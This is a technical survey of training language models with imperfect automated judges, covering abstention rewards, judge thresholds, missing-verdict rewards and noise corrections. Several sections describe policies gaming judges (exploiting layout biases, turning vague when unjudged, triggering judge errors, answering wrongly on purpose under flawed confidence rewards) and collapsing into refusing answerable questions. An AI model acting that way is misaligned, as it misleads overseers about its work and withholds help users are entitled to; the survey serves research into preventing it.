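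They ran this three times for each of the six combinations of model and question set. On average, true reward was 0.2 points lower than it was after training with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher. Qwen refused to give 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to give 11%.

When a policy is trained on labels chosen by its own vote, and the vote is recomputed during training, it tends to collapse over a long run because the policy gives an answer more often each time that answer wins. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training stayed stable when the labels were fixed from the original model. Fixed labels keep their original mistakes, but the policy mostly memorises these as answers to individual questions.

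Yue and Vance did not run a recomputed vote themselves. Unlike the earlier methods, theirs also rewards "I don't know" when the votes are scattered, so fixing the labels may not explain all of its stability.

The method depends on how many votes the developer requires. When refusing earns a reward of 0.5, an answer should pass only if answers with that many votes are right at least half the time. Llama's answers on PopQA reached that accuracy at 8 votes out of 32, but Qwen's on TriviaQA, the third question set, needed 29. Requiring only 20 therefore rewarded many of Qwen's confident mistakes. The trained model answered nearly every question and scored 3.4 points below a model trained with the answer key. Two earlier runs that required 27 votes scored 0.4 points above a model trained with the answer key.

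Requiring too many votes brings back a version of the original problem, since the model is less confident about former states than about present-day ones. When all 32 votes had to agree, Llama refused 59% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 24%. Finding the right number of votes takes labelled questions, and a hundred may not be enough, since estimates from that many ranged from 15 to 31 votes for Qwen on TriviaQA.

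The fixed vote can compete with an answer key because policies carry very little of what they learn from the key over to new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model. The untrained model sampled 32 answers to each question and refused the questions where those answers agreed least, refusing as many as the trained policy did. Policies trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained on the fixed vote scored 1.4 below. Training mainly taught the policies to do with one answer what the untrained model needed 32 to do. Better judges helped a little. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on the fixed vote, and policies trained with a Qwen judge that could see the right answer scored 3.1 higher.

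### When a policy refuses every question

In 31 of the 814 runs, the policy answered "I don't know" to at least 95% of new questions. Even training with the answer key could cause this. On NQ-open, the remaining question set, the key was a list of short strings that rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, spread across all kinds of questions. Four of the six Qwen runs trained with this key ended in complete refusal, compared with none of the 18 runs that used the fixed vote.

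*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. It studies a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for refusing. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Doubling Yue and Vance's rewards and subtracting 1 gives this rule with λ = 1, so the threshold is one half.

Let P be the probability of answering a question, v the log odds of answering, v₀ their value before training, q the chance of being right and β the weight of the KL penalty. For a single question, training changes v at the rate

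$$\frac{dv}{dt}=P(1-P)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the average gain from answering. The last is the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model. If each question had its own v, the policy would settle close to the right decision on each one. In a language model, though, raising the probability of "I don't know" on one question also raises it on others.

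Suppose λ = 1 and the model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. Answering gains an average of 0.6 per question on the first half and loses 0.8 on the second, for an overall average loss of 0.1. If all the questions share one v, training lowers it, and the policy refuses questions it would usually get right. Recovery is then slow because the factor P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 when the policy answers half the time to 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. This factor multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty, so the penalty has little effect when the policy has moved furthest.

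Che and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, tracking 500 questions the model usually got right. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to below 1%, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. The probability stayed near 100% when they removed the reward signal from questions the model found hard. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast and began to recover only after about 6,300 updates.

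The composition of GRPO groups adds to the pressure to refuse. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals always get a positive advantage. Early in the paper's training runs on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, these were the most common of the groups that affected refusal. Once every output in a group is a refusal, all the advantages are zero.

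Che and colleagues' first condition for collapse is that answering everything loses on average. This held for Qwen on NQ-open, where only about 26% of its answers matched the answer key. It must also have held for Llama, whose match rate on NQ-open was below 40%, but Llama stopped at refusing 70% of questions, so the condition, though necessary, is not sufficient.

Accuracy can also improve fast enough to prevent a collapse. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right on 70% of grade-school mathematics problems. By the same rule, answering lowers the expected reward when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.3. The model kept answering in one run with a penalty of about 2.9, but collapsed in two runs with a penalty of about 9.

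The theory does not cover everything that went wrong in Yue and Vance's collapsed runs. The four Qwen policies trained on the NQ-open key lost much of their ability to answer correctly, as well as their tendency to answer. When forced to answer, they were right on only 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the policy answer every question during training and report its confidence. The reward combines correctness and calibration, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only when the policy is in use. Because the policy always answers during training, reporting low confidence does not cut off its training signal as refusing would. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and calibration improved. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity and have not tested confidence stated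 in words.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that keeps refusal out of training. Three models were trained for accuracy alone, and their answers were then withheld if a separate estimator rated its confidence in them below a threshold. The error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL when both methods answered the same share of questions. TruthRL trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With the threshold method, a developer can also change how often the model answers without retraining it.

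## Judges that withhold a verdict when unsure

Yue and Vance's strict judges rejected some answers that they rated as very probably right. A judge could instead withhold its verdict in such cases. This helps only if the judge is unsure in the cases where it would otherwise be wrong, and if the training software can handle a missing verdict without adding new bias.

### Chow's rule

How sure a judge should be depends on what its mistakes cost. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong verdict cost 1, a withheld verdict c and a right verdict nothing. If an output is right with probability p, accepting it costs 1 − p on average and rejecting it costs p. The cheapest choice is therefore

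$$\begin{cases}\text{accept} & \text{if } p>1-c,\\ \text{withhold} & \text{if } c\le p\le 1-c,\\ \text{reject} & \text{if } p<c.\end{cases}$$

At c = 0.2, the judge withholds its verdict when p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is above 0.5, it never withholds, because even a coin flip has a lower expected loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the judge doesn't need to know p exactly. At c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same verdict.

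The two kinds of mistake can carry different penalties. If a false negative is penalized half as much as a false positive, the expected penalty for rejecting is p/2, and at c = 0.2 the judge should reject anything with p below 0.4.

All of this assumes p is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a judge, that means one threshold for accepting and another for rejecting. A developer would have to set both with labelled data.

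### A threshold with a guarantee

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) worked out how to set such a threshold for judges that compare two answers. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of human raters.

The judges' own probabilities were poor estimates of their accuracy. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72.4% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.217. Jung and colleagues instead calculated confidence using "simulated annotators". The judge sees five examples of a rater's past choices and predicts that rater's verdict on the new pair of answers. It does this for five raters and averages the probabilities. If the five simulated raters give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.7.

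This cut the gap to 0.095. Most of the improvement came from averaging over different prompts, since examples with random labels had already cut the gap to 0.113. The new confidence was still only a rough guide to whether a single verdict was right. Given one right and one wrong verdict, GPT-4-turbo's confidence was higher for the right one 72% of the time, up from 64%.

Jung and colleagues set the threshold using about 500 comparisons labeled by people. They start at a confidence of 0.999 and count how many verdicts above it disagree with the human labels. From this count they compute an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which so few errors would still occur with probability δ. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the target error rate α.

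When α and δ are both 10%, the smallest sample that can pass is 22 accepted verdicts with no errors. A sample of 200 accepted verdicts passes with at most 14 errors, so at that size the developer has to observe an error rate of 7% or lower to certify a rate of at most 10%.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled comparisons, the accepted verdicts on new comparisons agree with people at a rate of at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds only if the new comparisons come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It covers the accepted verdicts as a whole, so the error rate on one kind of question can be much higher than α.

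Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B judges each comparison first. If it is unsure, it passes the comparison to GPT-3.5, which can pass it to GPT-4-turbo. The system withholds a verdict only if all three are unsure. The table shows how many comparisons received a verdict and how often the accepted verdicts met the target over 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers.

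| Method | Summaries judged | Target met | Chats judged | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no withholding | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, threshold from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Using the observed error rate without a safety margin missed the target about half the time. Adding the margin seems to have only slightly reduced the number of comparisons judged, since the cascade with the margin judged about as many as GPT-4 did without one. Either way, trying to meet the target left around 40% of comparisons without a verdict.

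People also found the comparisons harder when the judges withheld a verdict. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 81.5% of raters sided with the majority when the judges had withheld a verdict, compared with 90.2% when the judges had given one. If raters had chosen at random, the average would have been between 69% and 75%.

### Searching, shortlisting and escalating

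Several papers extend this approach. *SCOPE* (2026) also certifies an error rate for comparisons, using a confidence estimate designed to cancel the judge's preference bias. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two answers. Its judge returns a shortlist that contains the human favourite with high probability, and names a winner only when it can certify the choice.

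In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web, reads the results and judges again. If it is still unsure, it withholds its verdict. With a target error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of TriviaQA questions without searching.

This method has two thresholds, one for each attempt, and the proof covers a pair fixed in advance. But Badshah and colleagues search many pairs for the one that yields the most verdicts. This brings back the winner's curse, because the chosen pair may have passed by luck on the labelled examples. They also report a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs. Jung and colleagues need no such correction for a single judge, because they test its thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.

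Escalation can also save money. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a commercial judge, JEV, that returns probabilities without any text and costs 277 times less than GPT-6 Astra. They passed the pairs with uncertain verdicts, 31% of 1,610, to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of questions, where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

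A safety margin also helped here. With about 100 labels, setting the threshold by a lower bound on accuracy instead of observed accuracy cut the risk of losing more than two points from 45% to about 5%.

Escalation corrects an error only if the first judge has low confidence in its verdict and the stronger judge gets the case right. When JEV's confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%. When JEV was completely confident, the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items, and both were wrong on about 2%. Some of these apparent errors are probably due to faulty labels. In one of the test sets, a human reviewer checked 26 items that both judges had apparently missed and found that the evidence did not support 24 of the labels. Escalation would not help in cases where both judges really are wrong.

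### Filling in a missing reward

GRPO needs a reward for every output in a group, so a developer must choose a reward to replace a withheld verdict. Suppose the judge gives three outputs rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and withholds its verdict on the fourth. Filling in 0 gives the fourth output an advantage of −1, the same as the output the judge rejected. Filling in the mean of the other three, 2/3, leaves the group's average at 2/3, so the fourth output's advantage is zero.

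The table gives the unjudged output's advantage for other groups of four.

| Other three rewards | Fill in 0 | Fill in 0.5 | Fill in their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −1.73 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −0.58 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +1.73 | 0 |

A fixed reward of 0.5 for an unjudged output can favor that output, depending on the rest of its group. If the other three outputs score zero, the group average is 0.125, and the unjudged output's advantage is +0.375 in versions of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation. With the division, its advantage is +1.73, as high as if the judge had accepted this output alone. On hard questions, the policy would learn to write whatever the judge cannot assess. The same happens if the judge's preference between two answers reverses when their order is swapped and the developer scores this tie as half a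 win.

Filling in the mean also has a smaller side effect: it lowers the standard deviation, which increases the size of the judged outputs' advantages. In the example, these are +0.82, +0.82 and −1.63, whereas the three judged outputs on their own would get +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. If a judge gives verdicts on only two of eight outputs, one right and one wrong, their advantages double from ±1 to ±2. A developer can avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation from the judged outputs alone and setting the unjudged outputs' advantages to zero.

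If a judge withholds its verdict on a whole topic, the neutral signal also leaves the policy's errors on that topic uncorrected. Withholding is still better than assigning a reward of 0 when the policy can earn a reward for "I don't know", because the zeros would train it to refuse questions it can answer.

### Why calibration is not enough

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a judge that accepts 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 each is calibrated on those answers if 90 of them are correct.

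Now suppose the ten wrong answers all have an elaborate layout and the other ninety do not. If the policy starts using that layout in half of its outputs, and those outputs are still wrong, only half of the accepted answers will be correct. The judge still gives each answer a confidence of 0.9, so Chow's rule with c = 0.2 still accepts them all. Training can easily cause this shift. On a question the policy cannot answer, the judge may reject three plain attempts and accept a fourth with the elaborate layout, which then gets an advantage of +1.73.

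Li and colleagues measured a similar weakness on RM-Bench, which presents the same right and wrong answers in different styles. Among JEV's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the right answer was written more elaborately, compared with 7.9% when the wrong answer was. A policy trained on these verdicts might exploit this weakness, but Li and colleagues did not train one.

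In another test, confidence did not indicate whether a verdict was right. Li and colleagues asked three judges to find invented claims in 200 general responses, without any source to check them against. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91, and GPT-5.4 agreed 56.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96. JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Agreement among judges can also mislead. Kohli calculates that a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges of average accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time. His own panel's unanimous verdicts were right far less often.

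Recalibrating a judge on a few labelled examples does not reliably improve its probabilities on new ones. Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which uses a single setting to make all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme. They fitted the setting separately for each of three tasks, but on new examples JEV's probabilities improved on only one task and got worse on the other two. The outputs also keep changing during training, so the developer would need fresh labels as well.

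Jung and colleagues found their guarantee more robust to a change of models. They set thresholds on comparisons between some chatbots and tested them on comparisons between others. The accepted verdicts met the target level of agreement in more than 90% of runs, but when the target was 90%, the cascade judged only 31.8% of comparisons. None of the chatbots had been trained against the judges, so the test covered unfamiliar answers but not answers selected to fool the judges.

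### Weighting rewards by uncertainty

A judge doesn't have to choose between a full verdict and none. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a method called UARM, in which the reward model predicts a range for each reward as well as a single value. They adjust the ranges on held-out data so that 90% of them contain the true reward. A wide range counts as a noisy measurement and shrinks the output's advantage:

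$$A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-m}{s},$$

where n is the noise estimated from the width of the output's range, and s² is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a useful response a score of 8 and a long, repetitive one full of buzzwords a score of 20. The four scores average 9, so the useful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66. UARM gives the long response a low weight because the reward model's score for it is uncertain.

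This reduces the long response's influence on the policy, but the useful response, with a score of 8, still gets a negative advantage because the formula subtracts the ordinary average of 9. For example, if the long response has a noise variance of 100 and the others have none, its advantage falls to about +0.40, but the useful response's advantage also drops, from −0.15 to −0.23. Using the same weights to compute the average would lower it to about 6 and make the useful response's advantage positive.

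Pan and colleagues tested how well the reward model predicts a dataset's ratings on the half of the test set where it is most certain. On three datasets, UARM explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best rival method on each. This is evidence that the ranges identify unreliable scores on ordinary data. They did not train a policy, leaving the effect on training to future work, and they warn that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy changes.

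Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train policies, though in simple simulated environments and not on language. The method, UARD, has two measures of uncertainty. One is the disagreement u among five estimates of an action's value v, and the other is the disagreement w among three raters. With Singha's settings, the agent chooses the action with the highest

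$$\frac{v}{1+u+w}.$$

If u is 1 and w is 2, an action worth 8 counts as only 2, and the agent would prefer a certain 3.

In the main test, an agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps. Each visit to a trap gave 4 points but was harmful by the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and the UARD agent 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. On a smaller grid, measuring both kinds of uncertainty without discounting the rewards reduced visits only from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting by disagreement among value estimates alone reduced visits to 4, discounting by disagreement among raters alone reduced them to 9, and discounting by both reduced them to about zero.

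These numbers depend on how Singha simulated the three raters, which were all programs. One scored the traps accurately, one gave them moderately high scores, and one scored them erratically, so the raters disagreed exactly where the reward was wrong. If all three had made the same error, w would have been zero. A penalty for disagreement fails in the same way when the members of an ensemble share an error.

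The agent also did not do the task well, even though it avoided the traps. On the smaller grid, its true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, which is still negative, while the return it observed was 9.1. By Singha's definition, the gap between observed and true return is therefore 13.1, but the paper reports 3.2.

### When it pays to be unclear

UARM and UARD both shrink uncertain scores towards a neutral value, whether the score was good or bad. In UARD, an action scored −4 with the same uncertainty as before counts as −1, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certainly worth −4. A neutral reward for withheld verdicts has the same effect, because an output that is too vague to judge gets an advantage of zero, while a clearly wrong one gets a negative advantage.

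A policy could exploit this if it can tell when an attempt is going badly. Suppose the judge is accurate on clear outputs, the group's average reward is m, and an attempt has a probability q of being right. Relative to the average, the attempt earns an expected q − m if it is written clearly, and zero if it is so vague that the judge withholds a verdict. The policy therefore benefits from being vague whenever q is below m, and this incentive grows as the policy improves. At an average of 0.9, the policy does better by being vague on any attempt with less than a 90% chance of being right.

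The incentive applies only to weak attempts. The advantages of the judged outputs sum to zero, so clear writing in itself is neither rewarded nor penalized.

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Singha tested whether policies learn to be unclear. The closest evidence comes from rewards that depend on a policy's stated confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that a badly designed reward can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model that states a confidence of c scores 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a right answer and −2c² for a wrong one. If it has a 30% chance of being right and says so, it scores −0.12 on average. It can score about 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence near zero. Halving the weight on confidence raises the honest answer's average score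 to 0.09 and removes the incentive. Their experiments found that models do exploit such rewards on some questions in real datasets. Yue and Vance's policies likewise gave up whole categories of answers when "I don't know" had a guaranteed reward, although in that case the judges' false negatives pushed them towards it.

Scoring withheld verdicts as 0 removes the incentive to make attempts unclear, because no clear attempt can score lower. But it also brings back the false negatives that withholding was meant to avoid.

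A developer could instead audit some of the withheld cases by asking an expert for the missing verdict. Random audits alone would only weakly deter vague attempts. If experts check 10% of withheld outputs and their verdicts replace the neutral reward, a vague attempt loses on average only a tenth of what a clear one would. With m at 0.67 and q at 0.2, the loss is 0.047 instead of 0.47. Counting each audited output ten times would make the average losses equal, but a few audits would then dominate the updates.

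The developer could also use the audits to set the reward for all withheld outputs. If experts find that 30% of them are right, each gets a reward of 0.3, and being vague raises the expected reward only for attempts with less than a 30% chance of being right. If the policy starts making more of its wrong answers vague, the share found right falls, and the reward falls with it. The developer would have to skip groups in which every judged output scores 0, or stop dividing by the standard deviation, because that division turns any positive reward in such a group into an advantage of +1.73.

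No one has reported testing such audits in training. Badshah and colleagues flag withheld cases for human review but do not carry out the review. Human verdicts collected by Jung and colleagues suggest that reviewers would struggle with some of these cases. When raters are nearly evenly split on which of two answers is better, one expert's verdict is close to random, and a developer would need several people per case to get a label worth training on.

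## Correcting a judge with a small set of trusted labels

Jung and colleagues used about 500 human labels to decide which of a judge's verdicts to keep. A developer can also use trusted labels to measure how often the judge errs and then correct for its error rate. This works fairly well for estimating a model's average accuracy, but less well in training, where the developer needs to know which verdicts are wrong as well as how many.

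### Recovering the true pass rate

If a judge accepts a share a of right outputs and a share b of wrong ones, and a share t of a model's outputs is right, the judge accepts p = ta + (1 − t)b of them all. Solving for t gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

$$t=\frac{p-b}{a-b}.$$

If a judge accepts 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and passes 62% of a model's outputs, these rates imply that (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.42/0.70, or 60%, of the model's outputs are right. The denominator is J, the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs.

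The raw figure was nearly right here only because the two kinds of error almost offset each other. The same judge would give a score of 41% to a model that is right 30% of the time, and 83% to one that is right 90% of the time. It also shrinks differences between models, so a ten-point improvement appears as seven points.

The developer has to estimate a and b from labelled outputs, and errors in those estimates carry over. With m₁ right and m₀ wrong outputs in the labelled set, they add a variance of about

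$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left(t^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_1}+(1-t)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_0}\right).$$

With 100 of each, the standard error in the example is 3.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. More verdicts from the judge can't narrow that interval. For a judge that accepts 60% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, the standard error would be about 18 points, which makes the estimate almost useless.

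The formula also shows where labels are most useful. If 95% of a model's outputs are right, uncertainty about a matters far more than uncertainty about b, so most of the labels should go to right outputs, which are used to estimate a. Lee and colleagues adjust the split between right and wrong outputs as labels come in.

The correction remains valid if the new model's accuracy differs from that of the model that supplied the labelled outputs, provided a and b stay the same. The four alternatives that Lee and colleagues compare with it are all biased then. But a policy in training can change b. Suppose it learns to write outputs that raise b from 20% to 50%, and only 30% of its outputs are right. The judge again passes 62% of them, and the formula with the old error rates again returns 60%.

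A judge's error rates can also differ between models that weren't trained against it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) describe an extreme case in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grade models against its own answers. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 plus 10 more. The judge marks the extra right answers wrong, so it scores the first model at 95% and the better one at 90%.

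If error rates vary with something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues estimate and correct separately within each range of lengths, then average the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into its estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. Both methods need separate labels for each group.

### How many labels a judge can save

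A developer with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled outputs that are right. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the model's outputs, the standard error is 3.5 points in the example, about the same as for the corrected judge. The errors of the two estimates are nearly unrelated, so averaging them cuts the standard error to about 2.4 points, which would take 400 labels without the judge. Using the judge therefore halves the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

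Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample, and that the method knows nothing about the questions beyond the labels and verdicts. No unbiased method can then make the labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example, ρ² is almost exactly one half, which gives the factor of two.

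Their main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the judge is also 90% accurate. At best, the judge rejects all of the wrong outputs and an equal number of right ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. The factor is then 1.8, so a developer who needs the precision of 1,000 labels must still buy about 556. If the judge instead errs only by accepting wrong outputs, it accepts every output and saves no labels, although it is still 90% accurate.

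Dorner and colleagues computed the factor for several judges on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, it stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

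Lee and colleagues' results on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, fit this pattern. The stronger judges they tested came closer, but none was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to beat the same number of human labels used directly. By the arithmetic above, a judge would need that same accuracy before combining the two methods saved more than half the labels.

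The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the theorem allows a factor of up to 20. Checking a solution to a puzzle may meet that condition, but judging a new model with an older, weaker one does not. The theorem covers only estimates of an average score, so it does not limit what a policy can learn from a judge.

### Correcting the reward

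The same algebra gives a correction for training, called backward correction, which replaces each reward r with (r − b)/J. With the judge from the example, an accepted output earns 1.14 and a rejected one earns −0.29. On average over the judge's errors, a right output then earns exactly 1 and a wrong output earns 0, as they would from a perfect judge.

In ordinary GRPO this has no effect, because shifting and rescaling all rewards alike leaves the advantages unchanged. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways around this. One is to skip the division by the group's standard deviation. The other is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards, found by subtracting the variance that the judge's errors are expected to add.

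They tested the version without division on five small models, flipping verdicts at random at known rates. In the runs below, the judge accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones, so J was 0.3. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Policy | Task | Perfect judge | Noisy judge | Noisy judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
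| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

In the four models that lost accuracy, the correction recovered between a quarter and a half of what they lost. It fixes the average reward but leaves each individual verdict as likely to be wrong as before.

Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, here 3.3, so it can't change which outputs training favours. It has the same effect as taking larger steps and weakening the KL penalty, so a developer who tuned those two settings might get much of the gain without measuring any error rates. One result is consistent with this: under milder noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% when trained with a perfect judge. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest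 that the correction also acts as regularization, but the original steps may have been too small, or the KL penalty too strong, for this model.

They also used real reward models as judges. To estimate the judges' error rates, they set aside a fifth of GSM8K, about 1,494 questions, and altered numbers in half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. One reward model, AceMath-7B, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. With the correction, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain they report, and Qwen3-0.6B's rose by 2.3 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

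Two things weaken this evidence. An answer with an altered number may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes, so the true false positive rate in training was probably higher than 2.0%. The gains are also hard to separate from chance. El Mansouri and colleagues did one run that corrected the rewards but kept the usual division, which by their own algebra should train exactly like uncorrected GRPO. That run ended at 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for the uncorrected one. The full correction reached 79.1%, and this 2.6-point gain over the uncorrected run is smaller than the 3.7-point difference between the two runs that should have matched.

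### Correcting with one error rate

Backward correction divides by J, so it becomes erratic when J is small. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate. It weights the updates so that on average they point in the direction a perfect verifier would give.

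If e is the judge's false negative rate, a developer can give each accepted output a weight of e and each rejected output a weight of e − 1. With e = 0.1, a right output gets +0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 one time in ten, which averages zero. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong outputs, a wrong output averages −0.7, which is −J, where J is 1 minus the false negative and false positive rates. Training then pushes the model away from wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, and the developer doesn't need to know the false positive rate.

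Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based verifier has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. When the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues say the method effectively changes the learning rate, which fits Rad and colleagues' finding that random errors mainly slow learning.

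Rechecking can also correct individual verdicts. TinyV, another method that Gupta and Joshi cover, sends rejected answers to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and rewards the ones that model accepts. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The method needs no assumption about error rates, but it also rewards wrong answers that the small model accepts, and nobody has reported how often that happens.

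### Why knowing the error rates may not help

Forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even when given the true error rates. With half the keys wrong, it and the four other modified algorithms finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct answers. On database queries, Zhu and Kang supplied the measured share of wrong entries, 62%, and the corrected models were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the repaired data. For GPT-OSS-120B, using the correction was significantly worse than using none.

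An accurate average of J can be wrong for every question. If J is 1 on the half of the questions with right keys and −0.4 on the half with wrong ones, the average is 0.3, so backward correction multiplies every update by 3.3. On the questions with wrong keys, this pushes the policy towards the wrong answer 3.3 times as hard as without correction.

Using separate error rates for each question would fix this, because dividing by −0.4 reverses the push. But a developer who knew which answer keys were wrong could just replace them or drop those questions.

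A policy can also learn to trigger the judge's errors. Once every output contains the trigger, the judge accepts everything, J is zero, and the rewards contain no information for a correction to recover. Remeasuring the error rates then would reveal the failure but not repair it. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against such errors.

### Alternating with a perfect verifier

Trusted verdicts can instead replace some of the judge's. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. In a run that would otherwise have collapsed, the same frequency slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step.

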